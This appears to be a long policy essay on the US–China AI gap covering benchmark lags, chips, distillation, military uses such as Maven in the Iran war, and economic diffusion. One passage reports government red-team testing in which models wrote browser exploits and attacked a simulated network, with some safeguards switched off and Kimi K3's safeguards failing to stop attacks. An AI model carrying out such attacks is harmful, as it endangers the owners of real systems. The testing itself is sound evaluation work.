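- **By the calendar.** The frontier passed 151.6 on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. This is shorter because the frontier had recently moved faster than 14 points a year, and Gemini 3 Pro alone had raised it by about 3 points in a day.
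- **By the calendar, with a margin of error.** Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treats an open model as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154.2, the relevant date would be February 5, 2026, when better American models came out. The lag would then be two and a half months.

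Epoch's average of four months relies on the 5% rule, which resolves almost every doubt in the open model's favor. When Epoch requires the open model to score higher, the average rises to six months, which is probably the fairer estimate.

Epoch's estimates of four months for early 2026 and seven months for 2023 to 2025 use different rules and compare different groups of models, so they don't show that China nearly halved the gap. Epoch's earlier comparison of open and closed models, which ran to October 2025, found an average lag of three months, so by that measure the gap grew slightly.

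### Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and for a few days it looked as if China might have caught up. Kimi K3 immediately became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, the 35 included no tests of cybersecurity or of working with very long documents, and little serious mathematics.

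On the index from Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on a preliminary score. scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to need until late December 2026 to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April, a gap of eight to nine months. This projected gap is longer than the measured lags mainly because Anthropic's scores were rising by about 25 points a year and Moonshot's by 14.

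One result suggests that Chinese models' strong performance isn't limited to public tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came a close second to Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work using thousands of complicated files. However, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

The gap was much larger in cybersecurity. In a joint assessment published a week after the launch, British and American government testers asked models to write programs that exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the strongest American models achieved it for about 20 of the 41.

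The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. The network had no defenders, so it was easier than most real targets. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

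### Estimates from the autumn

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the US lead on the LiveBench benchmark had shrunk to 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The scale has a real zero, unlike an Elo rating, but it also has a ceiling of 100. Measured from that ceiling, DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's.

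On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of the total came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. The company changed several benchmarks at once, so the private tests may not explain the whole difference, but the old index evidently favored open models. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

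Nobody seems to have carefully converted those 18 points into months. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months if American labs block distillation, but gives no calculation. The best recent estimate is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only cybersecurity and found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model in that field. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the best Chinese models are somewhat more than half a year behind the best public American ones, with a smaller gap in everyday use.

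All of these estimates leave out models that the public can't use. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it, and even after the announcement only selected partners could use it. Epoch lists unreleased models as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too short. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, and Anthropic says they are beginning to keep their best models proprietary, so comparisons that use only open weights could come to understate China's capabilities. Withheld models mostly matter for what a lab can do itself, such as building its next model, because a hospital or an army without access can't benefit from them.

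### Chips, power, money and people

China leads on several measures outside the models themselves, and American commentators often cite these as signs that it is about to win. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks most of them matter little at the frontier. Qian argued in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026) that people mistake China's resources for useful capabilities.

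| Measure | Leader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | United States | Huawei's 2026 output equals about 4% of Nvidia's, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites |
| Electricity | China | Generates about twice as much as the United States (Qian) |
| Private investment | United States | $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's (Caixin Global) |
| Notable new models | United States | 50 in 2025, against China's 30 (Caixin Global) |
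| Keeping top researchers | United States | 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025 (Qian) |
| Research papers | China | 41% of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33% in 2021 (Caixin Global) |
| Industrial robots | China | Installs more of them (Caixin Global) |

The 4% figure measures total processing performance, and the same analysis expects it to fall to 2% in 2027. It compares two companies rather than two countries. Nvidia sells to much of the world, and Chinese labs use American chips as well as Huawei's, but Google and Amazon also make large numbers of AI chips. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

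According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion operations per second at the low precision that many models run on, while Nvidia lists 50 quadrillion for its Rubin R200. Nvidia's chip also moves data to and from memory about five times as fast.

China's electricity helps it run less efficient chips, but most of it goes to industry, and more power can't make up for a lack of chips. Power could matter more later if American developers had plenty of chips but not enough electricity to run them.

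The private investment figure excludes Chinese government funds, which invested about $184 billion in AI between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, far too little to close the gap.

Talent is harder to score, because many Chinese researchers work abroad. They make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States. American labs attract them with compute and money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Qian puts Chinese pay at about an eighth of the American level, apparently without that adjustment. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with a drop of 80% in 2025 alone, according to Caixin Global. A country can rely for several years on the researchers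 it already has, so a fall like this would affect comparisons of models only after a delay.

### How do Chinese labs stay so close?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines three ways a lab with less compute could catch up: developing better ideas, copying other labs' ideas, and training on the answers of other labs' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that lab more than it helps labs with more compute.

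Chinese labs also develop new methods. DeepSeek invented MLA, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is speculative. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to use compute more efficiently. But testing ideas also takes compute, and labs use most of theirs for experiments, so those with more compute can test more ideas. Chinese labs also publish many of their methods, which American labs can then adopt.

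Copying an idea takes less time than coming up with it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several other labs built their own within months. Still, a follower has to work out what the leader did and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leader moves on. This explains fairly well why a lag of some months persists, but not how a lab with a tenth of the compute keeps the lag so short.

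Distillation helps the follower much more than the leader. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough for this kind of training, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch roughly estimates that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs several times over. A threefold saving would shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage to a little over threefold. But the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models scored only 28.9% in the same competition, and a lab that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

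Distillation has become a dispute between governments. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report from November. Developers everywhere do distill models, and the practice isn't illegal in itself. The United States objects to the scale and to breach of contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

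An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which fits Epoch's estimate better. Since about August to October 2025, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 wondered whether this marked the start of large-scale distillation. But there are other possible reasons for the faster improvement, since catching up is easier than leading and the labs may have trained for the kinds of task that the index measured.

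Chinese labs also have more American chips than the export rules were meant to allow. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. According to American officials and press reports that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Renting chips was simpler, and the controls didn't cover it until November 2026. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in data centers in Southeast Asia. Nobody outside these companies knows how much compute they got this way, so some of the apparent efficiency of Chinese labs may come from chips that the estimates missed.

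Rented chips and distillation also complement each other, because a lab needs compute to train on the answers it has collected. Both are becoming harder for Chinese labs to use. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu AI has delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with American labs' new defenses against distillation. DeepSeek is also moving its software to Huawei's chips, so its next few models should show more clearly how far Chinese labs can get with less American help.

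## Does a lead in AI become military power?

A lead of about six months in frontier models gives the United States more military power only if three conditions hold. The better model has to let armed forces do something useful that an older one can't. Those forces have to put it into service before a rival fields something similar. The advantage then has to last long enough to affect a war, or at least the threat of one.

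The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined these steps in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank, because its military value depends on what people build with it. His cautionary example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918, but its strength was in battleships, and it wanted planes mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare, so Britain gained little from having been first.

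According to Horowitz's "adoption capacity" theory, who benefits from an innovation depends on what it costs and how much a military has to reorganize to use it. High costs favor rich countries, while the need to reorganize often hurts the leading power, because its officers see little reason to change what has worked. The US Navy, for example, passed over an armed drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, and spent the money on a refueling drone to support piloted jets. Software for analyzing drone video met less resistance because it didn't threaten pilots' standing.

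How long a military lead lasts also depends on where the technology comes from. Commercial technology spreads quickly, because companies sell it abroad and competitors copy it. Horowitz therefore expected a short first-mover advantage if armed forces mostly adapted civilian AI. Rivals would have systems of similar quality and might compete on numbers instead. He expected a longer advantage if the important systems, such as software that coordinates an entire battle, had no civilian counterpart. In 2018 he couldn't tell which would happen. So far armed forces have done some of both, plugging commercial models into platforms designed for military use.

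In his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon, the theorist of the commitment problem, argues that getting an AGI's inventions into service would depend on people. If an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, people would still have to build factories, set up production and make thousands of decisions about how to operate the swarms. They would disagree about many of these decisions, and a more intelligent adviser could not remove the disagreements. Fearon allows that some problems are mostly computational, and that solving one of them can have practical effects almost immediately.

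If he is right, an AI lead should help soonest in cyber operations and much later in anything that needs new hardware. AI might also speed up the slower work, by designing production lines or taking over staff work so that fewer people have to agree. But a military would first have to decide to hand over that work.

### Maven in the Iran war

The best evidence on targeting comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the data company Palantir. Maven puts information from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024 the American military headquarters for the Middle East was already feeding it data from 179 sources.

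Maven's image-recognition models mark possible targets. A user picks one, compares the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as were possible before Maven, according to CSIS.

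The system's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can question such a model in ordinary language and use it to find patterns across thousands of detections. Claude also ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

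Both figures are an insider's estimates. If they are roughly right, the larger gain came from specialized models that don't depend on having the world's best chatbot. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, so outsiders can't tell how much worse it would have done with a language model six months older. The difference may be small for searching documents and drafting reports, since Chinese models come closest to American ones in everyday tasks like these.

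AI also cut the time needed to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the head of Air Force special operations, cited in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

The war with Iran did not bear out what a speaker at a Palantir event had claimed, that a system able to cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to seconds "makes an adversary obsolete" (Al-Monitor's paraphrase). American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, and their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says this achieved his military objectives by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. But *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) found in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz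 was effectively under blockade, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. After that, finding targets faster could not help much. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

The war with Iran is a poor guide to a war with China, though. The United States had overwhelming air power in Iran even without Maven, so AI probably changed the pace of the war more than its outcome. In a war over Taiwan, many of the targets would be ships and mobile missile launchers, and a warning that arrives half an hour late is useless if the target has moved. China could also do much more than Iran to disrupt the satellites and data links that Maven relies on.

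### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Military Times cites the UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168 people. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

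The Pentagon hasn't released its findings. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, officials familiar with the findings told Bloomberg that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven therefore presented the school as a military facility. These officials also blamed the compressed schedule and heavy reliance on AI. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people. They thought the base had probably been on a list of fixed targets that analysts had compiled over decades, while the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

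These accounts are compatible. People made the original error, and the pace of the campaign left less time to catch it. A model that compared old and new satellite images might well have detected the new wall and separate entrance, and an ordinary web search would have found the school's website. The Pentagon had the technology to check its list but apparently hadn't made such checks routine, and having a better model than China's doesn't fix that.

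In another error, in the spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as an official intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. One source told CNN the incident had "almost started a war", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

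The Pentagon announced a plan in January to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff. A military can evidently hand out chatbots quickly, but its staff take longer to get into the habit of checking the output. Until they do, a military with more AI may also make more mistakes.

### Drones in Ukraine

The best AI models matter less in Ukraine's drone war than one might expect. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have fitted some drones with software that follows a target by itself on the final approach. This software has to run on a cheap chip inside a single-use drone. A frontier model needs a data center, so it can help engineers write the software but can't run on the drone. Both armies also get around jamming without AI, by steering drones through a thin fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind them.

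Automatic targeting still misses many targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that it captures less than half of them because the enemy uses camouflage. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has probably improved since then, but a better model still can't identify objects that the camera didn't capture, and the enemy keeps changing its camouflage.

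This is close to Horowitz's commercial scenario. Both armies can buy similar parts and adapt similar software, and they copy each other's improvements within months. Much depends on how many drones each can build.

### Cyber operations after Mythos Preview

Cyber operations need no new factories, so a lead in models should matter there first. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it and often chain several flaws together to take control of a system. Claude Mythos Preview can do all of this with little human help. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. It argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure.

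The same ability helps defenders, as the jump in Firefox's bug fixes showed. In his reply to Anthropic, Jeffrey Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. He reads the account by Mozilla, Firefox's developer, as evidence that many of its systems were already fairly well protected.

But Firefox is a favorable case for defense, because Mozilla employs security engineers and most copies of the browser update themselves. A water utility may run twenty-year-old software that nobody maintains. Finding a flaw makes a country safer only after thousands of organizations install the fix, while an intelligence agency needs only a small team and one organization that hasn't installed it. A government with a lead in cyber models could therefore probably use that lead to attack before it could secure its own country.

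The lead seems to be short. Barry estimates that the United States has about half a year to repair the flaws its models find before open-weight models can find them too. But an attacker can use a temporary lead to gain a longer-lasting advantage. Someone who breaks into a network and installs a backdoor can keep using it until the owner discovers it, even if both sides have equally good models by then.

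### Logistics and planning

A general-purpose technology may change armed forces most outside of weapons, though weapons get most of the attention. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* found that electricity transformed militaries over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. AI may follow the same pattern, since much of a military's work is moving supplies, scheduling repairs and writing plans.

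American forces already use AI for some of this. In Iran, Maven identified which unit was best placed to hit a target and suggested attack routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also speeds up the often slow process of deciding what intelligence allies may receive. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, reports that American headquarters around the world have adopted such decision-support systems, and Ynet also lists budgeting and supply chains among the uses.

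The public evidence mostly covers how many people use these tools, not what they gain from them. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates from Palantir's claims about growth that it had roughly 80,000 a year later. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of the troops' "insatiable appetite" for it. But a supply officer may like a tool that has no effect on how much ammunition arrives. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, also warns that as the tools become normal, armed forces risk trading human judgment for speed.

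### What China's armed forces are doing

Much less is public about China. Anthropic says China's military is already buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for offensive cyber work. Chinese strategists call the wider program "intelligentization" and see it as a way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it.

Buying a system doesn't show that a unit can use it in combat. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there is no Chinese combat record to compare with the one from Iran.

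Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that even if the two countries' AI were equally good, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses, and that its industrial base might then give it a commanding lead. Ding thinks China would be slower to put AI to use. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and in a forthcoming paper he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between civilian industry and the military.

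Ding's evidence is a good reason to doubt that Beijing can simply order its armed forces to absorb AI. But a military can do better than the economy around it in areas its leaders prioritize, and that wouldn't show up in averages across all businesses. Amodei's point about industry is harder to dismiss. If AI spreads fast enough that both sides' drones are about equally good, the outcome depends more on how many each side has, and China's factories could matter more than America's lead in models.

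### Weeks or decades?

Anthropic's claim that a government can field a new military capability "in weeks, not years" has a narrow basis. In ChinAI, Ding traces it to a discussion of Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing military equipment has shrunk to weeks. But changing the software on a small drone is a much smaller job than changing how an army plans a campaign. Ding also says there is a lot of evidence of hype about AI in drones.

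Slow fielding doesn't necessarily cancel a lead. Suppose that China reaches a given level of AI *L* months after the United States, and that the two armed forces need *F*(US) and *F*(China) months to put it into service. The American military advantage then lasts

*L* + *F*(China) − *F*(US) months.

If China's models lag by seven months and both militaries take sixteen months to field a capability, the American advantage begins sixteen months after the US model is ready and lasts seven months. If China needs only eight months, it fields the capability a month before the United States does. If it needs thirty, the American advantage grows to 21 months. The lag between the models accounts for most of the military advantage when fielding takes weeks, but differences in how quickly the two militaries field the capability can easily outweigh that lag when fielding takes years.

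The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, nine years before the Iran war. Adding a language model took less time. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and American forces were using Claude against Iran within sixteen months. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in 2026 that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and couldn't easily "turn on a few other models", because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

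Getting the services to work together is even slower. The Pentagon has been trying since 2019 to connect the sensors and commanders of all its services. In April 2025, government auditors found that it still had no framework to guide the effort and wasn't tracking progress toward concrete goals.

Anthropic's figure of "weeks" is therefore plausible for updating a system that troops already use, but much too short for adopting a new way of fighting. Ding's figure of decades may be too long, because electricity needed wires and generators, while a new model can reach every Maven user through an existing network. Judging by the record, the kinds of change that made the most difference in Iran seem to take one to several years. That is longer than the present gap between American and Chinese models, so the advantage depends at least as much on the two militaries as on the labs.

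### Whose lead is it?

The American lead belongs to companies, and the government has to persuade or compel them to share it. Google worked on Project Maven at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The dispute with Anthropic was more serious because the Pentagon by then relied on the company's model.

Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon had accepted these limits, but it demanded the right to "any lawful use" when the two sides renegotiated their July 2025 contract. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work, and Trump gave all federal agencies six months to stop using it. American forces were reportedly still using Claude in the Iran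 campaign on March 11, when DefenseScoop described the designation as recent.

In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

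The United States can lead in AI while its armed forces are cutting themselves off from one of the best American models. The loss is limited because OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide their models on classified networks, and the best American labs are ahead of China's. The government could depend much less on a lead that only one company held.

China's party-state has more ways to pressure its companies, and many of their best models are open-weight, so the Chinese military can download those without negotiating terms. Its access to the most sensitive discoveries is less certain. Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities might require a lab with a model like Mythos Preview to report the flaws it finds to the government. Ding accepts that this gives Anthropic's warning some validity, but he cites a study that found the rules vague about whom they cover and doubted that the responsible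 ministry could handle all the reports. A model that finds thousands of flaws would add to the ministry's workload.

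## Does a lead in AI become economic power?

Over several decades, the size of a country's economy limits what it can spend on its armed forces. AI could therefore change the balance of power mainly by making one country's economy grow faster than the other's. Two theories explain how a new technology might do that, and a six-month lead is worth much more under one than the other.

According to leading-sector theory, a country rises by dominating a new industry. Its companies invent a product, earn unusually high profits while nobody else can make it, and spend part of those profits on staying ahead. A book review published by the IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing this view. The usual example is Britain, whose inventions transformed its textile and iron industries before its rivals could catch up. On this theory, economic power comes from the AI industry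 itself, so the country whose companies sell the best models and chips pulls ahead.

Ding rejects this theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a general-purpose technology makes a country powerful as businesses throughout the economy learn to use it. The gains arrive decades after the invention and come from many industries. They depend less on brilliant inventors than on large numbers of competent engineers, so Ding looks at the systems countries use to train them, which he calls "skill infrastructure".

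Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), British productivity didn't take off until decades after the spinning machines were invented, so a few inventions in cotton can't explain the growth. Ding credits the slow spread of machinery and factories, helped by a growing supply of mechanics. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its manufacturing.

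### Why Japan didn't overtake the United States

The third case is the most useful for thinking about China, because a challenger took the lead in the newest industries and still did not overtake the leading economy. In the 1980s Japanese companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to become the world's leading economy. In the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level, and its total output reached 71%. Its economy then stalled, and growth from 1990 to 2019 was less than 1% a year.

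Ding argues that Japan was good at making computers but the United States was better at using them. A retailer that buys computers gains little until someone writes software to connect the tills to the warehouse and managers change how they order stock. That takes a lot of programmers, most of whom will never invent anything. American universities trained programmers in large numbers, unlike Japanese ones, so computers changed service industries much less in Japan.

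The benefits also came late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American labor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade. Much of the improvement came from industries that used computers, such as retail and wholesale trade.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviewers disagree about how much the Japanese case proves. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen consider it strong support for Ding's argument, because leading-sector theory predicted a change of leadership that never came. David Kang thinks Japan was too small. With about half as many people as the United States, it would have needed roughly twice the American output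 per person to have the larger economy. Ding replies that he measures power by a combination of size and efficiency, and that Japan came close enough to be a serious challenger.

Kang is right that Japan was never likely to pass the United States in total output, so we can learn little about computers from its failure to do so. Ding's theory could still explain why Japan nearly caught up in output per person and then fell back, but so could other causes. Japan's property and stock market bubble burst around 1990, its banks carried bad loans for a decade, and its working-age population began to shrink. The case is fairly clear evidence that leading in new industries isn't enough, but weaker evidence that a shortage of programmers held Japan back.

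Kang's point about size matters more for China. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match total US output. Ding puts China's GDP at about 65% of America's at market exchange rates, a lower share than Japan reached at its peak. Adjusted for China's lower prices, however, its economy has been larger than America's for about a decade.

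Daniel Drezner, another of the reviewers, objects that the theory helps to explain the past but gives governments little to act on. He argues that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will become general-purpose, and that if the gains take decades, governments must make the important decisions long before any politician sees the results. Ding answers that researchers can spot likely candidates by checking how many kinds of patents mention a technology. If Ding is right, the choices countries make in the 2020s about training engineers could matter a great deal, but because the gains would take decades, nobody would be able to tell by 2030 who had won.

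### How many people and businesses use AI?

According to Ding's theory, adoption is a better guide than benchmarks to which country will gain. But the adoption figures are even less consistent than the benchmark results.

Microsoft estimates generative AI use from anonymized data on Windows devices. It estimated that 33.0% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 18.8% of working-age people worldwide, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States ranked 21st in the world, well behind Singapore and Norway. An earlier Microsoft estimate for China was 15.4%, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

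Chinese figures are far higher. The China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026, over half the population (Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026)). The research firm QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of dedicated AI apps in May, up 85% in a year, according to TechNode (2026). ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million.

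Microsoft's estimate for China is almost certainly too low by now, since it amounts to about 150 million people, fewer than half of Doubao's users. It is older than the Chinese counts, and Microsoft has little data on what people do on Chinese phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the data's coverage of parts of China is limited. According to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, Microsoft plans a broader measure, which should raise China's figure. Chinese people probably use AI at least as widely as Americans do, but they may not use it much. QuestMobile found that the average user spent 183 minutes a month in these apps, or about six minutes a day.

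Chatting with an app at home doesn't raise productivity, so use at work matters more. In China, 32.5% of generative AI users use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides, according to Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026). That is about 228 million people, or 31 for every 100 employed people. In an American survey from November 2025, about 41% of respondents used generative AI for work. The Chinese figure leaves out other kinds of work, such as programming, so the two countries may be close in workplace use too.

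Estimates of AI adoption by businesses depend heavily on who is asked. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 41% with two surveys of companies. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while a survey of senior leaders produced a figure of 78%. Most American firms are tiny, so counting each one equally makes adoption look low. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that the Census figure rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

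Comparable figures for Chinese businesses are hard to find. More than 30% of large Chinese manufacturers use AI, according to Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor*, citing the official Chinese report. This figure can't be compared with the American 18%, because large companies everywhere adopt AI sooner than small ones.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding argues that China is much better at inventing things than at spreading them, a gap he calls a "diffusion deficit". His precedent is the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But its factories were slow to adopt what its laboratories invented, and in 1969 the CIA found no major branch of Soviet industry whose average technology matched the West's. Productivity growth slowed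 in the 1970s, which surprised people who had judged the country by its science.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) gives Ding's evidence that China has the same problem. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Its businesses had also been slow to adopt industrial software and smart sensors. To compare the supply of AI engineers, Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. The United States had 159 and China had 29.

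In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Lisa Klaassen and Broderick McDonald (2026) accept Ding's theory but draw the opposite conclusion about China. They argue that it may already be years ahead in deployment. China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and runs 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. Hospitals in nearly every province use DeepSeek's models. The Chinese public is also more willing to use AI, with 72% saying they trust it, compared with 32% of Americans.

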